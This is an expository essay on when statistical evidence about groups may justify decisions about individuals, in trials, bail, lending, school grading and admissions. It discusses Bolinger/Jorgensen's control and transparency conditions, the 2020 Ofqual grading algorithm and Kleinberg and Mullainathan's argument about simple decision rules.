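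Sensitivity is little help with bail, because the defendant's record would look the same today whether or not he was going to attend his hearing next month. The incentive argument better separates his record from his district's arrest rate. A defendant who knows that missed dates will count has a reason to attend his hearings, but he can't noticeably change the arrest rate. The argument would also count against using a borrower's age, which repaying on time can't change.

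### Normality and knowledge

According to Bolinger's summary of the philosopher Martin Smith's view, evidence gives normic support to a claim if some explanation would be needed were the evidence true and the claim false. If the witness identified Alex and he didn't do it, something must explain the false identification, such as bad light or a grudge. If Alex was in the yard and didn't join in, no special explanation is needed, because five of the prisoners didn't.

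Smith's test captures the contrast between the two cases very well, but following it would make verdicts less accurate. Over 100 trials like the one with the witness, a court that used the test would convict about 15 innocent people. If it tried all 100 prisoners in the yard, it would acquit the 95 guilty ones to avoid convicting the five innocent ones. The test also would not allow a conviction on a DNA match alone. If one person in a million shares a profile, an innocent match is a coincidence that needs no more explanation than a winning lottery ticket. Yet many people would accept a verdict based on a match if the profile were rare enough.

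In bail decisions, the test would rule out most predictions. If a defendant who has missed two court dates attends the third, that isn't surprising, since 70% of such defendants do. Perhaps it would be surprising if someone who had missed all ten of his hearings attended the next one. A high arrest rate in a defendant's district would never make his attendance surprising.

In 2018, Sarah Moss and Georgi Gardiner each connected proof with knowledge. Moss argues that a court must know that the defendant is guilty, and that it can't know this if it ignores the possibility that he is an exception to the generalization. Gardiner argues that a wrongful conviction should result from some abnormal feature of the case. A court that relied on statistics could only tell an innocent prisoner "you win some you lose some", and would wrong him by doing so.

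Chiao finds this mysterious, because years in prison are no easier to bear if the cause was a mistaken witness. He adds that requiring knowledge gives too little weight to the harm of acquitting guilty people. Gardiner's position is stronger than Chiao allows. Someone whom a witness wrongly identified can look for the specific error and may be able to prove it on appeal, but the innocent prisoner in the yard has no error to find, because the court used a correct figure correctly.

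If a court must know that a defendant will miss his hearing, a model's prediction can never be enough, because every realistic feature allows exceptions. In a talk on algorithmic predictions in law, the philosopher Eleonora Cresto argues that such predictions don't give even probabilistic knowledge, but can justify a degree of confidence. On such a view, the knowledge requirement limits what a court may do with a risk score, but gives no reason to prefer the defendant's missed court dates to the district's arrest rate as a feature when both put the risk at 30%.

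### Risks to the other members of the class

In Bolinger's view, the two kinds of evidence have different stakes. Convicting someone means treating the question of their guilt as closed and no longer weighing the chance of error. She argues that this is rational only if the estimate is resilient, meaning that further evidence is unlikely to change it much, and the remaining doubt is too small to affect what one should do.

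A group's rate often changes when the group is defined more narrowly. If the court learned that Alex is a pacifist, and that only 5% of pacifists ever take part in assaults, the 95% figure would be much weaker evidence. A trend can even reverse within smaller groups. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but women did better within departments. They had applied in greater numbers to the departments that rejected most applicants.

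How much doubt a court can tolerate depends on the harm an error would do. Convicting Alex because of a group he belongs to exposes the group's other members to the same risk. This is especially serious if they can't leave the group, if courts use it repeatedly, or if membership is part of their identity, as with race or religion. By contrast, someone who freely signs a false confession has less reason to complain when the court believes it. Bolinger suggests that the same may hold, more weakly, for other avoidable behaviour that counts as evidence of guilt.

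A short calculation shows how much work the difference in stakes has to do. Let a false conviction be $L$ times as bad as a false acquittal, and let $p$ be the probability of guilt. Convicting has an expected cost of $(1-p)L$ and acquitting an expected cost of $p$, so a court should convict when

$$p > \frac{L}{L+1}.$$

To acquit Alex at 95%, $L$ must be at least 19, and to convict him at 85% on the witness's word, $L$ must be below about 5.7. The stakes in the yard must therefore be more than three times as high, though the prison sentence is the same, and it is hard to see why they would be. The prisoners in the yard are an accidental group that will probably never matter again, and Bolinger herself says that membership in such a group gives weaker grounds for complaint, at least if the prisoners were free to leave. Resilience can't explain the difference either if the story stipulates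 that no more evidence will ever turn up.

The account does better with the cases that matter most in practice. Bolinger points out that some people would accept a conviction in the yard case but object if the group were ethnic, and her theory explains why. It also applies to evidence that everyone calls individualized, such as eyewitness testimony. If eyewitnesses misidentify black men disproportionately often, black men have a complaint against relying on that testimony.

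For bail, her account gives a clear reason to treat the two features differently. If the court detained everyone with a 30% risk of missing court, 70% of the people it detained would have attended, whichever feature it used. But a rule based on district would detain a resident at every arrest, however reliably he had attended before, unless he moved, while a rule based on missed dates would not detain anyone who had kept his appointments. Bolinger, who now publishes as Renée Jorgensen, later developed these ideas into an account of the right to be treated as an individual.

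### Personal records and other people's outcomes

Missed court dates do better than the district's arrest rate on most of these tests. They are facts about the defendant, but the tool's 30% estimate still comes from other people's records. If he has missed two of four hearings, his own rate is 50%. The tool gives 30% because that is how often other defendants with two missed dates failed to attend.

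Bolinger recounts a related objection that the legal scholar Peter Tillers made in discussing the Shonubi case. A rule against inferring from groups to individuals would also exclude inferences from a person's own past behaviour, since these rely on generalizations about how past conduct relates to later conduct. Tillers concluded that the best case for excluding statistics rests on justice or social policy, and that it is wishful thinking to expect evidence to come only from the person concerned. If so, the reason to prefer a defendant's missed court dates to statistics about other people is that he was responsible for missing them. This reason is weaker if he was not responsible, for example because he was in hospital.

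### Whether a longer list makes evidence individual

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by adding features. The rate for all self-employed people clearly describes a group, but a score based on a thousand facts about Ana could seem to describe only her.

Kotsoglou argues that this hope is incoherent. If two people fit the same description, some further fact must distinguish them, and that fact could be used to narrow the class. Once each description fits only one person, there are as many classes as people. Each class then contains only the case to be predicted, like Loui's class of games identical to the Mets' next one. It is no longer a class, because it supports no generalization.

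The argument shows that narrowing the reference class cannot by itself reach the individual, but long feature lists can still be useful. A flexible model can score Ana even if nobody else shares all her features, because it also uses the records of people who merely resemble her. Her score may be unique to her, but it is still estimated from other people's loans, and adding features does not answer a critic who objects to that.

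The number of features also doesn't make ordinary evidence individualized. Suppose the prison has 500 facts about Alex on file, including his height, age and sentence length. If none of them bears on who joined the assault, his probability of guilt stays at 95%. One more fact, such as the guard's blood on his sleeve, would change the case, because the blood probably wouldn't be there if he had stood by the wall.

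DNA evidence is a harder case, since a profile is itself a list of features and its value depends on how rare the combination is. In a "cold hit", police find a suspect by searching a database for the profile from a crime scene. Suppose one person in a million has the profile and ten million people could have committed the crime. About ten innocent people would match, so the match alone makes it only about 9% likely that the suspect is the culprit. Kotsoglou calls such evidence undirected, and thinks it becomes specific if the suspect was also the victim's stalker. He adds that specific evidence doesn't have to be direct. In *McGreevy v DPP*, for example, a jury convicted a man of murder although there was no eyewitness, partly because of bloodstains on his clothes.

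The stalking matters, but it seems to work like any other evidence. If it made the suspect even 1% likely to be the culprit before the test, the match would raise this to about 99.99%. The stalking makes him a likelier culprit because stalkers in general attack their victims more often than strangers do, so this evidence also relies on a generalization about other people. The law on DNA alone is also less settled than the label "undirected" suggests. According to Kotsoglou, the English Court of Appeal has wavered between holding that a DNA match is insufficient by itself and holding that no principle prevents a jury from considering such a case.

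### The judge and the algorithm at bail

Chiao, a legal scholar at the University of Toronto, argues against the whole distinction because evidence about an individual also depends on generalizations from other cases. Eyewitness testimony is useful to a court only because people can usually recognize faces, remember them and report them accurately. A fingerprint or DNA match likewise counts as evidence only under an assumption about how often such patterns coincide.

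Chiao compares two bail hearings. In the first, a judge follows a risk assessment algorithm that weighs the arrested person's age, sex and alleged offence. In the second, a judge considers the person's age, sex, demeanour, alleged offence, criminal record, lack of steady work and drug problem, and orders detention. The second judge assumes that people with drug problems and no steady job are more likely to abscond. Chiao thinks the main difference is that the algorithm's generalizations have been tested against data, whereas the judge's come from personal experience and professional opinion.

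Others think a human hearing offers something more. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, argues that predictive algorithms are incompatible with the law's commitment to individualized justice, because their authority comes from whole populations, while courts have traditionally tried to get close to the actual person by evaluating them carefully. Chiao himself bases a version of this worry on the rule of law. A court is supposed to check that the state has lawful power over this defendant, and it arguably fails to do so if it establishes only that the state would have power over most people like him.

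He replies that the rule of law also requires courts to treat like cases alike. To do that, a judge has to compare cases on a limited number of dimensions and ignore the rest, as a model does. This is persuasive, but his example of a speed camera is less so. He suggests that automatic ticketing could protect drivers from arbitrary power if the cameras were accurate enough. However, a camera measures how fast one particular car was going, which is individualized evidence by nearly any of the tests. A closer parallel would be a system that fined drivers because most people with their type of car speed on that road.

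Chiao is right that judges generalize, but his two hearings also differ in that the algorithm uses a fixed list of features and the judge isn't limited to one. A defendant can tell the judge that he missed his last hearing because he was in hospital, and the judge can take that into account even if no defendant has ever said so before. A tool that records only missed dates will count the absence against him. But the same freedom allows a judge to rely on demeanour, or on an impression based more on race than on risk, without anyone being able to tell. Whether judges use this freedom well enough to do better than a fixed list is an empirical question, and we can't answer it by distinguishing statistical from individualized evidence.

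Demanding individualized proof can also harm the people it is supposed to protect. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man on death row in Georgia presented a study showing that killers of white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than killers of black victims. The US Supreme Court assumed the study was sound but rejected his claim because he hadn't shown that any official had discriminated against him personally. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Court refused to let about 1.5 million female employees sue together, partly because their figures concerned women at the company in general. Four of the nine justices dissented in each case. Chiao warns, based on these cases, against drawing a general rule from stories about buses and prison yards. Courts accept statistics in some other disputes, such as those over whether a trademark confuses consumers.

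### Verdicts about the past and forecasts

The thought experiments all concern past acts. Alex either joined the assault or didn't, and a witness or a clearer recording could have settled it. Similarly, someone could in principle have weighed Shonubi's earlier loads of heroin. When a court asks for specific evidence in such cases, that evidence might exist.

A bail decision concerns future conduct, which nobody can have witnessed. Chiao, following the philosopher Susan Haack, distinguishes the claim that someone probably did something from the claim that someone will probably do it. In the first claim, "probably" expresses doubt about a fact, while in the second, the probability is part of what the court has to establish. Bail law asks whether the accused poses an elevated risk of fleeing or offending. A group rate bears directly on that question, so rejecting it because it doesn't prove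 that the accused will flee would make little sense.

This answers much of the objection to statistical evidence in forecasting, but it makes the choice of features more important. More evidence about the assault should eventually lead everyone to the same answer, whichever class they started with. If Hájek is right that probabilities are relative to a class, nothing guarantees that people will agree in this way about a defendant's risk. A statute that allows detention for "high risk" without naming the permitted features could allow a defendant to be detained under one list of features but not under another. Ana's lender similarly refuses her under one list and accepts her under three.

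Lending rules can blur the distinction between a verdict and a forecast. Holm (2023), in *Statistical evidence and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of a bank whose rule is to approve a loan if the applicant will not default. The bank can't observe whether an applicant will default, so under this rule a score would be evidence about a fact, much as the bus company's market share is. But a lender that refuses Ana at an 18% risk of default can't believe that she will default, since it estimates that she is 82% likely to repay. It refuses her because too many defaults among people with her score would cost it money. In Bolinger's terms, the lender hasn't closed the question of whether she will repay and is only making a bet.

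A requirement of knowledge or normic support therefore gives little reason to object to the lender, because the lender makes no claim to which the requirement would apply. The arguments about incentives and about who bears the errors still apply, because they concern how a policy affects people over time. If a court detains a defendant because of his district's arrest rate, he loses his liberty as surely as if it had convicted him, and he could have done almost nothing to prevent it.

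## The view that features must be foreseeable and under a person's control

A defendant detained because of his district's arrest rate can object that the rate describes other people and that he had no way to avoid it. Renée Jorgensen, who wrote about the prison yard under the name Bolinger, bases her account of permissible features mainly on the second objection. She accepts that courts and police may predict conduct from group statistics, as long as people know in advance which features count and can choose to avoid them.

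In *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, Jorgensen (2021) sets aside faults such as biased error rates, since these are mostly problems of using a tool badly. She asks whether even a well-made tool would violate the right to be treated as an individual. Judges and philosophers often invoke this right, but it isn't obvious what it entitles people to.

### What the right protects

In the Shonubi case, Judge Newman wanted evidence of conduct for which the defendant was responsible. The simplest reading of the right to be treated as an individual, as a right to decisions tailored to the person, leaves this out. A sentencing tool with many features also tailors more finely than a judge who works with a few broad categories, and tailoring can leave a person worse off.

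Legal philosophers such as Antony Duff appeal to respect instead. They argue that the state must presume that each citizen is law-abiding until that citizen's own conduct defeats the presumption. This explains why it's wrong for the police to treat a man as a suspect because many men of his age and neighbourhood commit crimes. But once a court has properly established his guilt, the presumption no longer protects him, so it wouldn't stop a judge from lengthening his sentence because of his neighbourhood. Jorgensen thinks the state owes a convicted man more protection than that.

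The right might instead be a claim not to bear extra burdens because of one's social identity, or a claim to an explanation when the state uses force. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that citizens need such explanations to hold officials to account and change the rules. Jorgensen finds both ideas plausible but incomplete. Poverty, for example, may not be a protected identity, but people rarely choose it. And a man who learns exactly how his postcode lengthened his sentence still has grounds for complaint.

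She proposes that the right is a claim to a fair distribution of the benefits and burdens of public law, rather than a protection for a single interest. The burdens include searches, arrests, wrongful convictions and punishment. The benefits include rules that people can rely on and officials whom they can challenge. The state must be able to justify its procedures to each person subject to them, and a good average result is not enough. Suppose the police reduce crime in a city by searching the residents of one district every week. The safety of everyone else doesn't compensate a resident who has broken no law, and his neighbours' offences don't weaken his claim to be left alone.

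Jorgensen applies the same standard to practices that involve no prediction. American courts often release defendants before trial only if they pay a deposit, typically $10,000. The median yearly income of those who stay in jail because they can't pay is $15,109. The deposit therefore burdens the poor most, whether a judge or an algorithm sets it.

### Conditions on a predictor

Jorgensen derives three conditions that a feature must meet before the criminal justice system may use it as a predictor. She calls them control, transparency and burdens.

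The control condition follows from the idea that people should be able to avoid the law's penalties by obeying the law. If a high risk score brings penalties, people must be able to avoid the features that raise it. This rules out race and sex, as well as features that law-abiding people have little chance of escaping, such as a poor education or a home in a high-crime neighbourhood.

Transparency requires the authorities to publish which features count and roughly how, because people can't deliberately avoid a feature they don't know about, just as they can't deliberately obey a secret law. A model that searches old records for surprising correlations resembles a retroactive law, since it penalizes people for things that seemed harmless when they did them. Jorgensen opposes using unsupervised deep learning to find predictors of crime for this reason, which is separate from the difficulty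 of explaining its results.

She doubts that this reduces accuracy much. COMPAS, the tool at issue in Broward County, uses up to 137 features and is right about 68% of the time. A simple published formula with seven features did about as well, and so did one with only two, date of birth and number of prior convictions. This is good evidence against secrecy, but it raises a problem for the rest of her view, because nobody chooses their date of birth and the two-feature formula therefore fails the control condition.

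The burdens condition concerns burdens that nobody can avoid, such as the chance of a false alarm. Jorgensen allows these only if the people who bear them receive benefits that outweigh them. Airport screening is a plausible case, because the passengers who wait in the queue also get a safer flight.

### Choices, fixed features and changeable ones

The emphasis on control goes back to the legal scholar Barbara Underwood, who argued in 1979 that features beyond a person's control threaten autonomy more than any others. A man can influence what officials find if they judge him by his conduct, but not if they judge him by his sex.

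Underwood also warned against using some features that people do control, because penalizing a choice puts pressure on everyone who faces it. A parole tool developed in Chicago in 1933 used marital status, work history and past arrests to sort prisoners into nine groups. A prisoner might have improved his score by marrying, but few people would want the state to give him that reason to marry. Her argument therefore excludes both features that people can't choose and those they should be free to choose without official interference.

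Designers of risk tools instead distinguish between fixed and changeable features, which they usually call static and dynamic. Older tools relied on fixed features such as sex, age at first arrest and past convictions. Later ones added changeable features such as employment, current drug use and years since the last offence, so that a person's score could fall.

A person may have had control over a feature that they can no longer change. An offender can't erase a past conviction, but could have avoided it by obeying the law. Age changes every year, but nobody controls it. Using features that people control gives them a fair chance to stay out of the high-risk group, and using features that can change gives those already in the group a way to leave it. A tool that counts convictions but ignores the years since the last one gives people a fair chance to stay out of the group but no way to leave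 it.

Eric Holder, then US attorney general, conflated these ideas in 2014 when he criticized "static factors and immutable characteristics" in sentencing. His examples were education, socioeconomic background and neighbourhood, although people can study and move house. A better way to put the objection, in Jorgensen's terms, is that many people have no realistic chance to do so.

### Street crime and white-collar crime

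Few existing tools for bail or street crime could meet these conditions. For offences such as burglary and car theft, many of the strongest predictors measure disadvantage, including unemployment, low income, insecure housing and earlier contact with the police. Jorgensen would exclude these along with age, sex and race. She doubts that the remaining features would predict well enough to justify their use, because when she wrote, tools with only fixed features were outperforming those that added changeable ones. Preventing one burglary also does limited good compared with the harm of wrongly detaining someone.

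Courts could use the scores only to help people, for example by releasing defendants with low scores without a deposit. Jorgensen is wary of this too, because the benefit would go mainly to people without markers of disadvantage, and the public might lose interest in further reform once only marginalized groups were left in jail.

She is more hopeful about fraud, wage theft and other white-collar crime. These offences are easier to predict, and each tends to have more victims. The suspects are mostly well-off people for whom extra scrutiny is a nuisance, and they are less likely to belong to a group that already suffers injustice.

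This is persuasive for deciding whose accounts to audit, but less so for trials and sentences, which Jorgensen also mentions. An innocent accountant who goes to prison because of a risk score loses as much liberty as an innocent burglary suspect would, and by her own principle the benefit to fraud victims can't make up for that loss. His wealth may help him pay a lawyer, but it doesn't make the prediction depend any more on what he did.

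### The grades of 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. These included A levels, the exams taken at about 18 on which English university places largely depend. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), by the exam regulator Ofqual, sets out how the exams were replaced. Teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved in each subject and ranked the pupils.

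The teachers' A-level grades were high. They would have put 37.7% of entries at A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Ofqual also feared that some schools had been more generous than others, which would have been unfair to pupils with strict teachers. It therefore used the teachers' ranking but, in larger classes, replaced their grades with a distribution that came mainly from earlier pupils' results in the same subject at the same school. For each grade $k$, the predicted share of this year's class with that grade or better was

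$$P_k = c_k + r(q_k - p_k).$$

Here $c_k$ is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got grade $k$ or better. The shares expected from national data on pupils with similar earlier exam results are $q_k$ for this year's class and $p_k$ for the earlier pupils. The difference between them raises the prediction if this year's class is stronger than the earlier pupils and lowers it if the class is weaker. The factor $r$ shrinks this correction when many pupils have no earlier exam results.

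Ofqual gives a worked example of a school with 35 pupils in a subject. Of the 89 pupils who took it there over the previous three years, 95.5% had got an E (the lowest pass) or better. The new class was slightly stronger, so the predicted share rose to 95.5 + 0.89 × (97.5 − 95.9), or 96.9%. That left 3.1% for the fail grade, U, which is about one pupil in 35. Before a final national adjustment of the grade boundaries, the U went to the pupil whom the teachers had ranked last. The grade her teachers had given her played no part, even if it was a pass. If no earlier pupil at the school had failed, the same calculation would have given her at least an E.

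A pupil's own earlier exam results affected their grade only by shifting the prediction for the whole class. The top-ranked pupil could miss the highest grade if the school's past results included none and the class was no stronger than before. Improving schools were also at a disadvantage. If the share of top grades had been 10%, 20% and 30% in three successive year groups of equal size, the prediction would have started from the average of 20%.

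### Small classes and the withdrawal

The formula was too unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual relied on teachers' grades there. It measured size by the harmonic mean of the current class, $n_{\text{now}}$, and the number of earlier pupils, $n_{\text{past}}$:

$$H = \frac{1}{0.5/n_{\text{now}} + 0.5/n_{\text{past}}}.$$

If $H$ was below 5, pupils got their teachers' grades, and if it was above 15, the school's record determined the distribution of grades. In between, Ofqual blended the two. For a class of six with twelve earlier pupils, $H$ was 8, so the teachers' grades had a weight of 70% and the formula's grades 30%.

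The threshold affected subjects very differently. The formula alone fixed the distribution in 71% of the schools and colleges that offered psychology but in only 2% of those that offered German. Among pupils with earlier results on file, the share with an A or above ended up 15.8 percentage points higher than the national prediction in German, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics. Ofqual could have kept the national total down by further lowering grades in larger classes, but decided this would be unfair to the pupils in them. Whether other pupils' results counted against someone could still depend on how many classmates had chosen the same subject.

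Ofqual had said before results day that it would draw on schools' records. Schools Week (2021) published emails that include a warning that pupils would be "judged on their schools' prior attainment and not on individual merit". When the A-level results came out on 13 August, 39.1% of the teachers' grades had gone down and 2.26% had gone up, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Research Professional News reported that 35.6% of entries fell by one grade, 3.3% by two, and 0.2% by three or more.

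Ofqual defended the grades as reasonably accurate and the process as unbiased. Its *Executive summary* (2020) reports tests on 2019 data in which the predictions for 51 of 55 A levels were within one grade for more than 90% of pupils. Ofqual also found no evidence that the process had introduced bias against any social group. But an applicant can lose a university place over one grade, and the absence of group bias does little to address the complaint of the pupil ranked 35th.

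Scotland had already gone back to teachers' grades on 11 August (Research Professional News, *U-turn over exams fiasco sees A level students get teacher-assessed grades*), and Wales then did the same. England followed on 17 August. The system had produced "too many inconsistent and unfair outcomes", according to the UK government's *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*. Pupils received the teacher's grade if it was higher than the calculated one (Ofqual, *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level, Extended Project Qualification*, 2020). The A-level pass rate rose from 98.2% to 99.7% (Tes, 2020).

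Jorgensen's conditions fit the complaint closely, although she proposed them for criminal law. Ofqual was open about using schools' records, but by then no pupil could choose another school or improve the results of earlier pupils. Hard work could improve a pupil's rank but not the number of good grades available. Ordinary exams also reflect the quality of a school, but a pupil at a weak school can still do better than anyone expected. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor acknowledged the distress of pupils who had received results "for exams they never took".

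However, the episode doesn't prove that lack of control was the decisive fault. Many pupils may have thought their grades were wrong, and teachers who knew their work had provided more specific evidence. The reversal also didn't give pupils full control, because they can't choose a generous teacher any more than they can choose a successful school. The new policy mostly protected pupils from losing grades because of other people's results. A pupil with a strict teacher could still get a lower grade than an equally able pupil elsewhere.

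### How much control is enough

Few features are wholly chosen or wholly unchosen. Two defendants may both be able to avoid missing a court date, but one has a car and flexible hours, while the other has to give up a day's pay and take three buses. Jorgensen argues that everyone needs a fair opportunity, which means a good enough chance of avoiding the burden and perhaps also a chance not much worse than other people's. By this standard, a court can make using a feature fairer without changing the model, for example by offering transport or a choice of hearing dates.

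Employment history is a harder case because people seem able to change it, yet it often reflects disadvantage. *Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, 2021) describes a single mother whose work history has gaps because she couldn't find reliable, affordable childcare. She may really be a poor credit risk. But a lending model will treat her the same as an equally risky applicant who never faced such obstacles, even though she had much less control over her record.

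Jorgensen would keep such features out of criminal risk tools. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach want decision-makers to know more about applicants' circumstances, since hiding information makes it harder to see which cases are really alike. Their proposal helps the single mother more if the decision-maker will listen to her. But it also requires human judgment, which brings the risk of prejudice that leads people to adopt fixed lists. When the penalty is jail, excluding the feature seems safer, because a defendant shouldn't have to persuade an official that his unemployment wasn't his fault.

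### Gaming a published feature

Publishing the list of features may allow people to improve their scores without changing the conduct that the score is meant to predict. Jorgensen replies that this is a problem only if the feature is weakly linked to that conduct and people can easily change it without changing the conduct. Applicants who practise for a law school entrance test also get better at the reasoning they will need in law school. If the police announce that they watch large purchases of ammonium nitrate fertilizer, a would-be bomber who stops buying it will find it harder to make a bomb.

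A lender that penalizes self-employment is more exposed to gaming, because an applicant could take a nominal job at a friend's company and lower her risk score without becoming any more likely to repay. The control condition adds to this danger, since it selects features that people can change without undue difficulty. Missed court dates are harder to game, because the obvious way to keep a clean record is to attend.

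For criminal law, Jorgensen answers that a weak link between a feature and wrongdoing doesn't justify imposing serious burdens on people, least of all in secret. This is convincing for street crime. But she thinks the objections to secret predictors are much weaker for financial crime, where suspects may have the money and advice to adapt to a published list. Secrecy may be sensible when the only consequence is an audit, but it means giving up the requirement that people can foresee which features count.

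### When unchosen features help

Control can't be a general requirement, because doctors need to use features that patients don't control. Angelina Jolie didn't choose the mutation behind her 87% risk of breast cancer, but her doctors would have served her badly by ignoring it. Doctors also need to consider age when deciding whom to screen. In both cases the patient benefits from the prediction, and the doctor isn't holding her to a standard of conduct. Jorgensen herself contrasts medicine with law, and says that the law must not try to detect "social cancers" before they appear.

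The contrast depends on how people use the estimate. If a hospital short of beds gives older patients lower priority, they may object that they can't help their age. Yet many people would find it worse to turn away smokers, who had at least some control over their habit, because using a chosen feature in medicine can look like punishing people for the choice.

In the invented loan records, a strict control condition would hurt Ana. If job type counts as a choice and age doesn't, the lender can use only job type. It would then refuse Ana and every other self-employed applicant under 30, as it would under a law against using age, and no other applicant would gain a loan.

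This depends on the threshold. Young employees have a default rate of exactly 15%, so with a threshold of 14% the lender would refuse all 2,500 of them if it used age, but accept them if it used only job type. Adding an unchosen feature also can't lower everyone's score while the model stays calibrated. When the lender adds age, the scores of Ana's group fall by the same total amount as the scores of older self-employed borrowers rise.

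A defender can point out that Jorgensen's right concerns the state's power to search and punish, whereas a lender that refuses Ana isn't penalizing her for breaking a rule. The argument for control is strongest where officials use a score to impose a serious burden while enforcing rules, and where people can lower the score by following those rules. Missed court dates nearly fit this description, if courts excuse absences for reasons such as a hospital stay. Car insurance partly fits, since drivers can try to avoid accidents, and California requires insurers to give a driver's safety record the most weight. The argument is weaker for loans, where a borrower can't repay faster by changing her age but may still want the lender to know it.

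## Whether leaving out a sensitive trait helps the people it describes

If a law barred the lender from using age and left it with only job type, Ana would lose her loan, but a young employee's score would fall from 15% to 8%. The law would help some young people and harm others, even if lawmakers meant it to protect the young from judgments about their age.

Age, like race and sex, is a sensitive trait, meaning that many people think using it against someone needs special justification. Some hold that using such a trait against a person wrongs them even when the prediction is accurate. Others reply that leaving out a predictive trait makes a model's predictions less accurate, often for the people lawmakers wanted to protect.

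### The Cosmos Club

*On the epistemic costs of implicit bias* (Gendler, 2011) recounts a dinner that the historian John Hope Franklin gave at the Cosmos Club, a social club in Washington, in 1995, the evening before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. As he walked through the building, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. He suggested that she ask an attendant, and pointed out that all the attendants were in uniform. Franklin had been the club's first black member and was still one of very few, while nearly all of its many attendants were black.

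Gendler notes that the woman at the club doesn't seem guilty of ignoring base rates, the overall frequencies that people tend to neglect when they judge a single case. In one of Gendler's examples of this neglect, a pilot who identifies aircraft correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian jet in an area where 85% of the jets are Vietnamese. Most people trust the pilot, but the report has only a 41% chance of being right. The woman's assumption fit the base rates, but it was wrong, and almost everyone finds her mistake offensive.

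Part of the explanation is that she used the wrong reference class. Suppose there were 20 black men in the club that evening, 19 of them attendants in uniform and the other the historian in a suit. A black man there then had a 95% chance of being an attendant, but a black man in a suit had zero chance of being one. Once the woman took clothing into account, knowing the man's race would not have helped her any further. Chang and colleagues likewise conclude that clothing would have been the better class. Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, adds that the historian was eighty, very old for a club attendant, and that a man hosting a dinner probably behaves differently from the staff.

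But this diagnosis makes the objection depend on the uniforms. If the attendants had worn dark suits, race might have been the best clue she had. The philosopher Rima Basu describes a similar case, in which 90% of the valets at a restaurant are black and a customer in a hurry wonders whether the black man standing outside is one of them. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the share of valets who are black, not the share of black men outside who are valets. If nine black valets and 21 black diners stand outside over an evening, the customer's guess has a 30% chance of being right. But many people would still object even if the chance were 90%.

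In a passage that Gardiner quotes, Basu objects that race was a good guide at the Cosmos Club only because of the club's history of racism. Basu argues that anyone whose best evidence results from an unjust policy has to look for more evidence.

Bolinger instead applies her point about groups that repeatedly face the same risk. One mistaken request for a coat does little harm beyond the insult. But the woman is one of many people who take a black man's race as a sign of low status, and together their mistakes deprive black people of chances to show authority and to advance. Bolinger compares her to one of the thousand torturers in an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Each torturer presses a button that makes no victim's pain noticeably worse, but together they cause agony. A person who knows that many others are making the same inference has a stronger reason not to make it.

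Two variations on the story support this reading. In one, the historian goes to a Halloween party at another club dressed as an attendant, and a guest hands him her coat check. Her belief is as false as before, but he has little reason to complain because he chose the costume. In the other, a bored guest assumes he is an attendant and walks over to order a drink. She knows that all the staff wear nameplates and that she will discover any mistake before she speaks. Bolinger thinks it is acceptable for both guests to assume he is an attendant.

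The argument is stronger for a risk score than for a guest at a club, because guests vary in what they assume, while a model that penalizes a race does so every time. If most lenders buy the same model, the people it penalizes have few other places to borrow.

Gardiner argues against the idea that moral stakes change what the evidence supports. Because of racism, people with brown eyes make up a larger share of prisoners than of the general population. If moral stakes raised the standard of evidence, someone could be justified in believing that a random person probably has brown eyes but not that a random prisoner does, even though the evidence about the prisoner is stronger. Gardiner also points out that applying group rates to individuals can serve justice, since part of the injustice of high black imprisonment is that it makes each black person more likely to go to prison. Both points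 are good reasons to record race and study its effects, but neither shows that a court may raise a black defendant's score because of race.

### What a simpler rule costs

The formal case for fuller lists comes from a computer scientist and an economist, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*. They consider an institution that ranks applicants and admits a fixed share from the top. Each applicant has a set of features $x$ and belongs to an advantaged group $A$ or a disadvantaged group $D$. The applicant's true merit $f(x)$ depends only on the features, so two people with the same features deserve the same score whatever their group. The disadvantage lies in who gets to have the good features. If $\mu(x,A)$ and $\mu(x,D)$ are the shares of the population with features $x$ in each group, then whenever $f(x) > f(x')$,

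$$\frac{\mu(x,A)}{\mu(x,D)} > \frac{\mu(x',A)}{\mu(x',D)}.$$

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's model, the higher the average merit of people with a given combination of features, the larger the advantaged group's share of them. A simple rule uses only some of the features and gives everyone who matches on those features the same score, which is their average merit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan judge a rule by its efficiency, the average merit of the people it admits, and by its equity, the disadvantaged group's share of those people.

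An invented college shows what follows. It has 2,000 applicants, half from each group, and merit is the chance of graduating.

| Applicants | Chance of graduating | Advantaged | Disadvantaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong grades, strong essay | 90% | 600 | 100 |
| Strong grades, weak essay | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| Weak grades, strong essay | 40% | 100 | 200 |
| Weak grades, weak essay | 20% | 100 | 600 |

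The college has 500 places. To keep things simple, it stops reading essays and fills the places at random from the 1,000 applicants with strong grades. The next table compares this rule with three others.

| How the college fills 500 places | Expected graduates | Disadvantaged students admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Grades only | 390 | 100 |
| Grades and group | 400 | 0 |
| Disadvantaged applicants with strong grades and essays first, then grades only | 397 | 144 |
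| Grades and essay | 450 | 71 |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove two results, and the table illustrates both. One is that every simple rule has a more complex rival that is at least as good on both measures for any number of places, and better on both for some number of places. Here the rival admits the 100 disadvantaged applicants with strong grades and strong essays before anyone else. This results in seven more graduates and 44 more disadvantaged students admitted than under the rule that uses only grades.

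The other result is that ignoring one feature can give a college a reason to use group membership. A college that reads both grades and essays gains nothing by asking which group an applicant belongs to. If it stops reading essays, group membership becomes useful, because advantaged applicants with strong grades graduate 80% of the time and disadvantaged ones 70%. A college that cares only about graduates will then fill every place from the advantaged group. Disadvantaged applicants with excellent essays can no longer show what they can do, and their group now counts against them.

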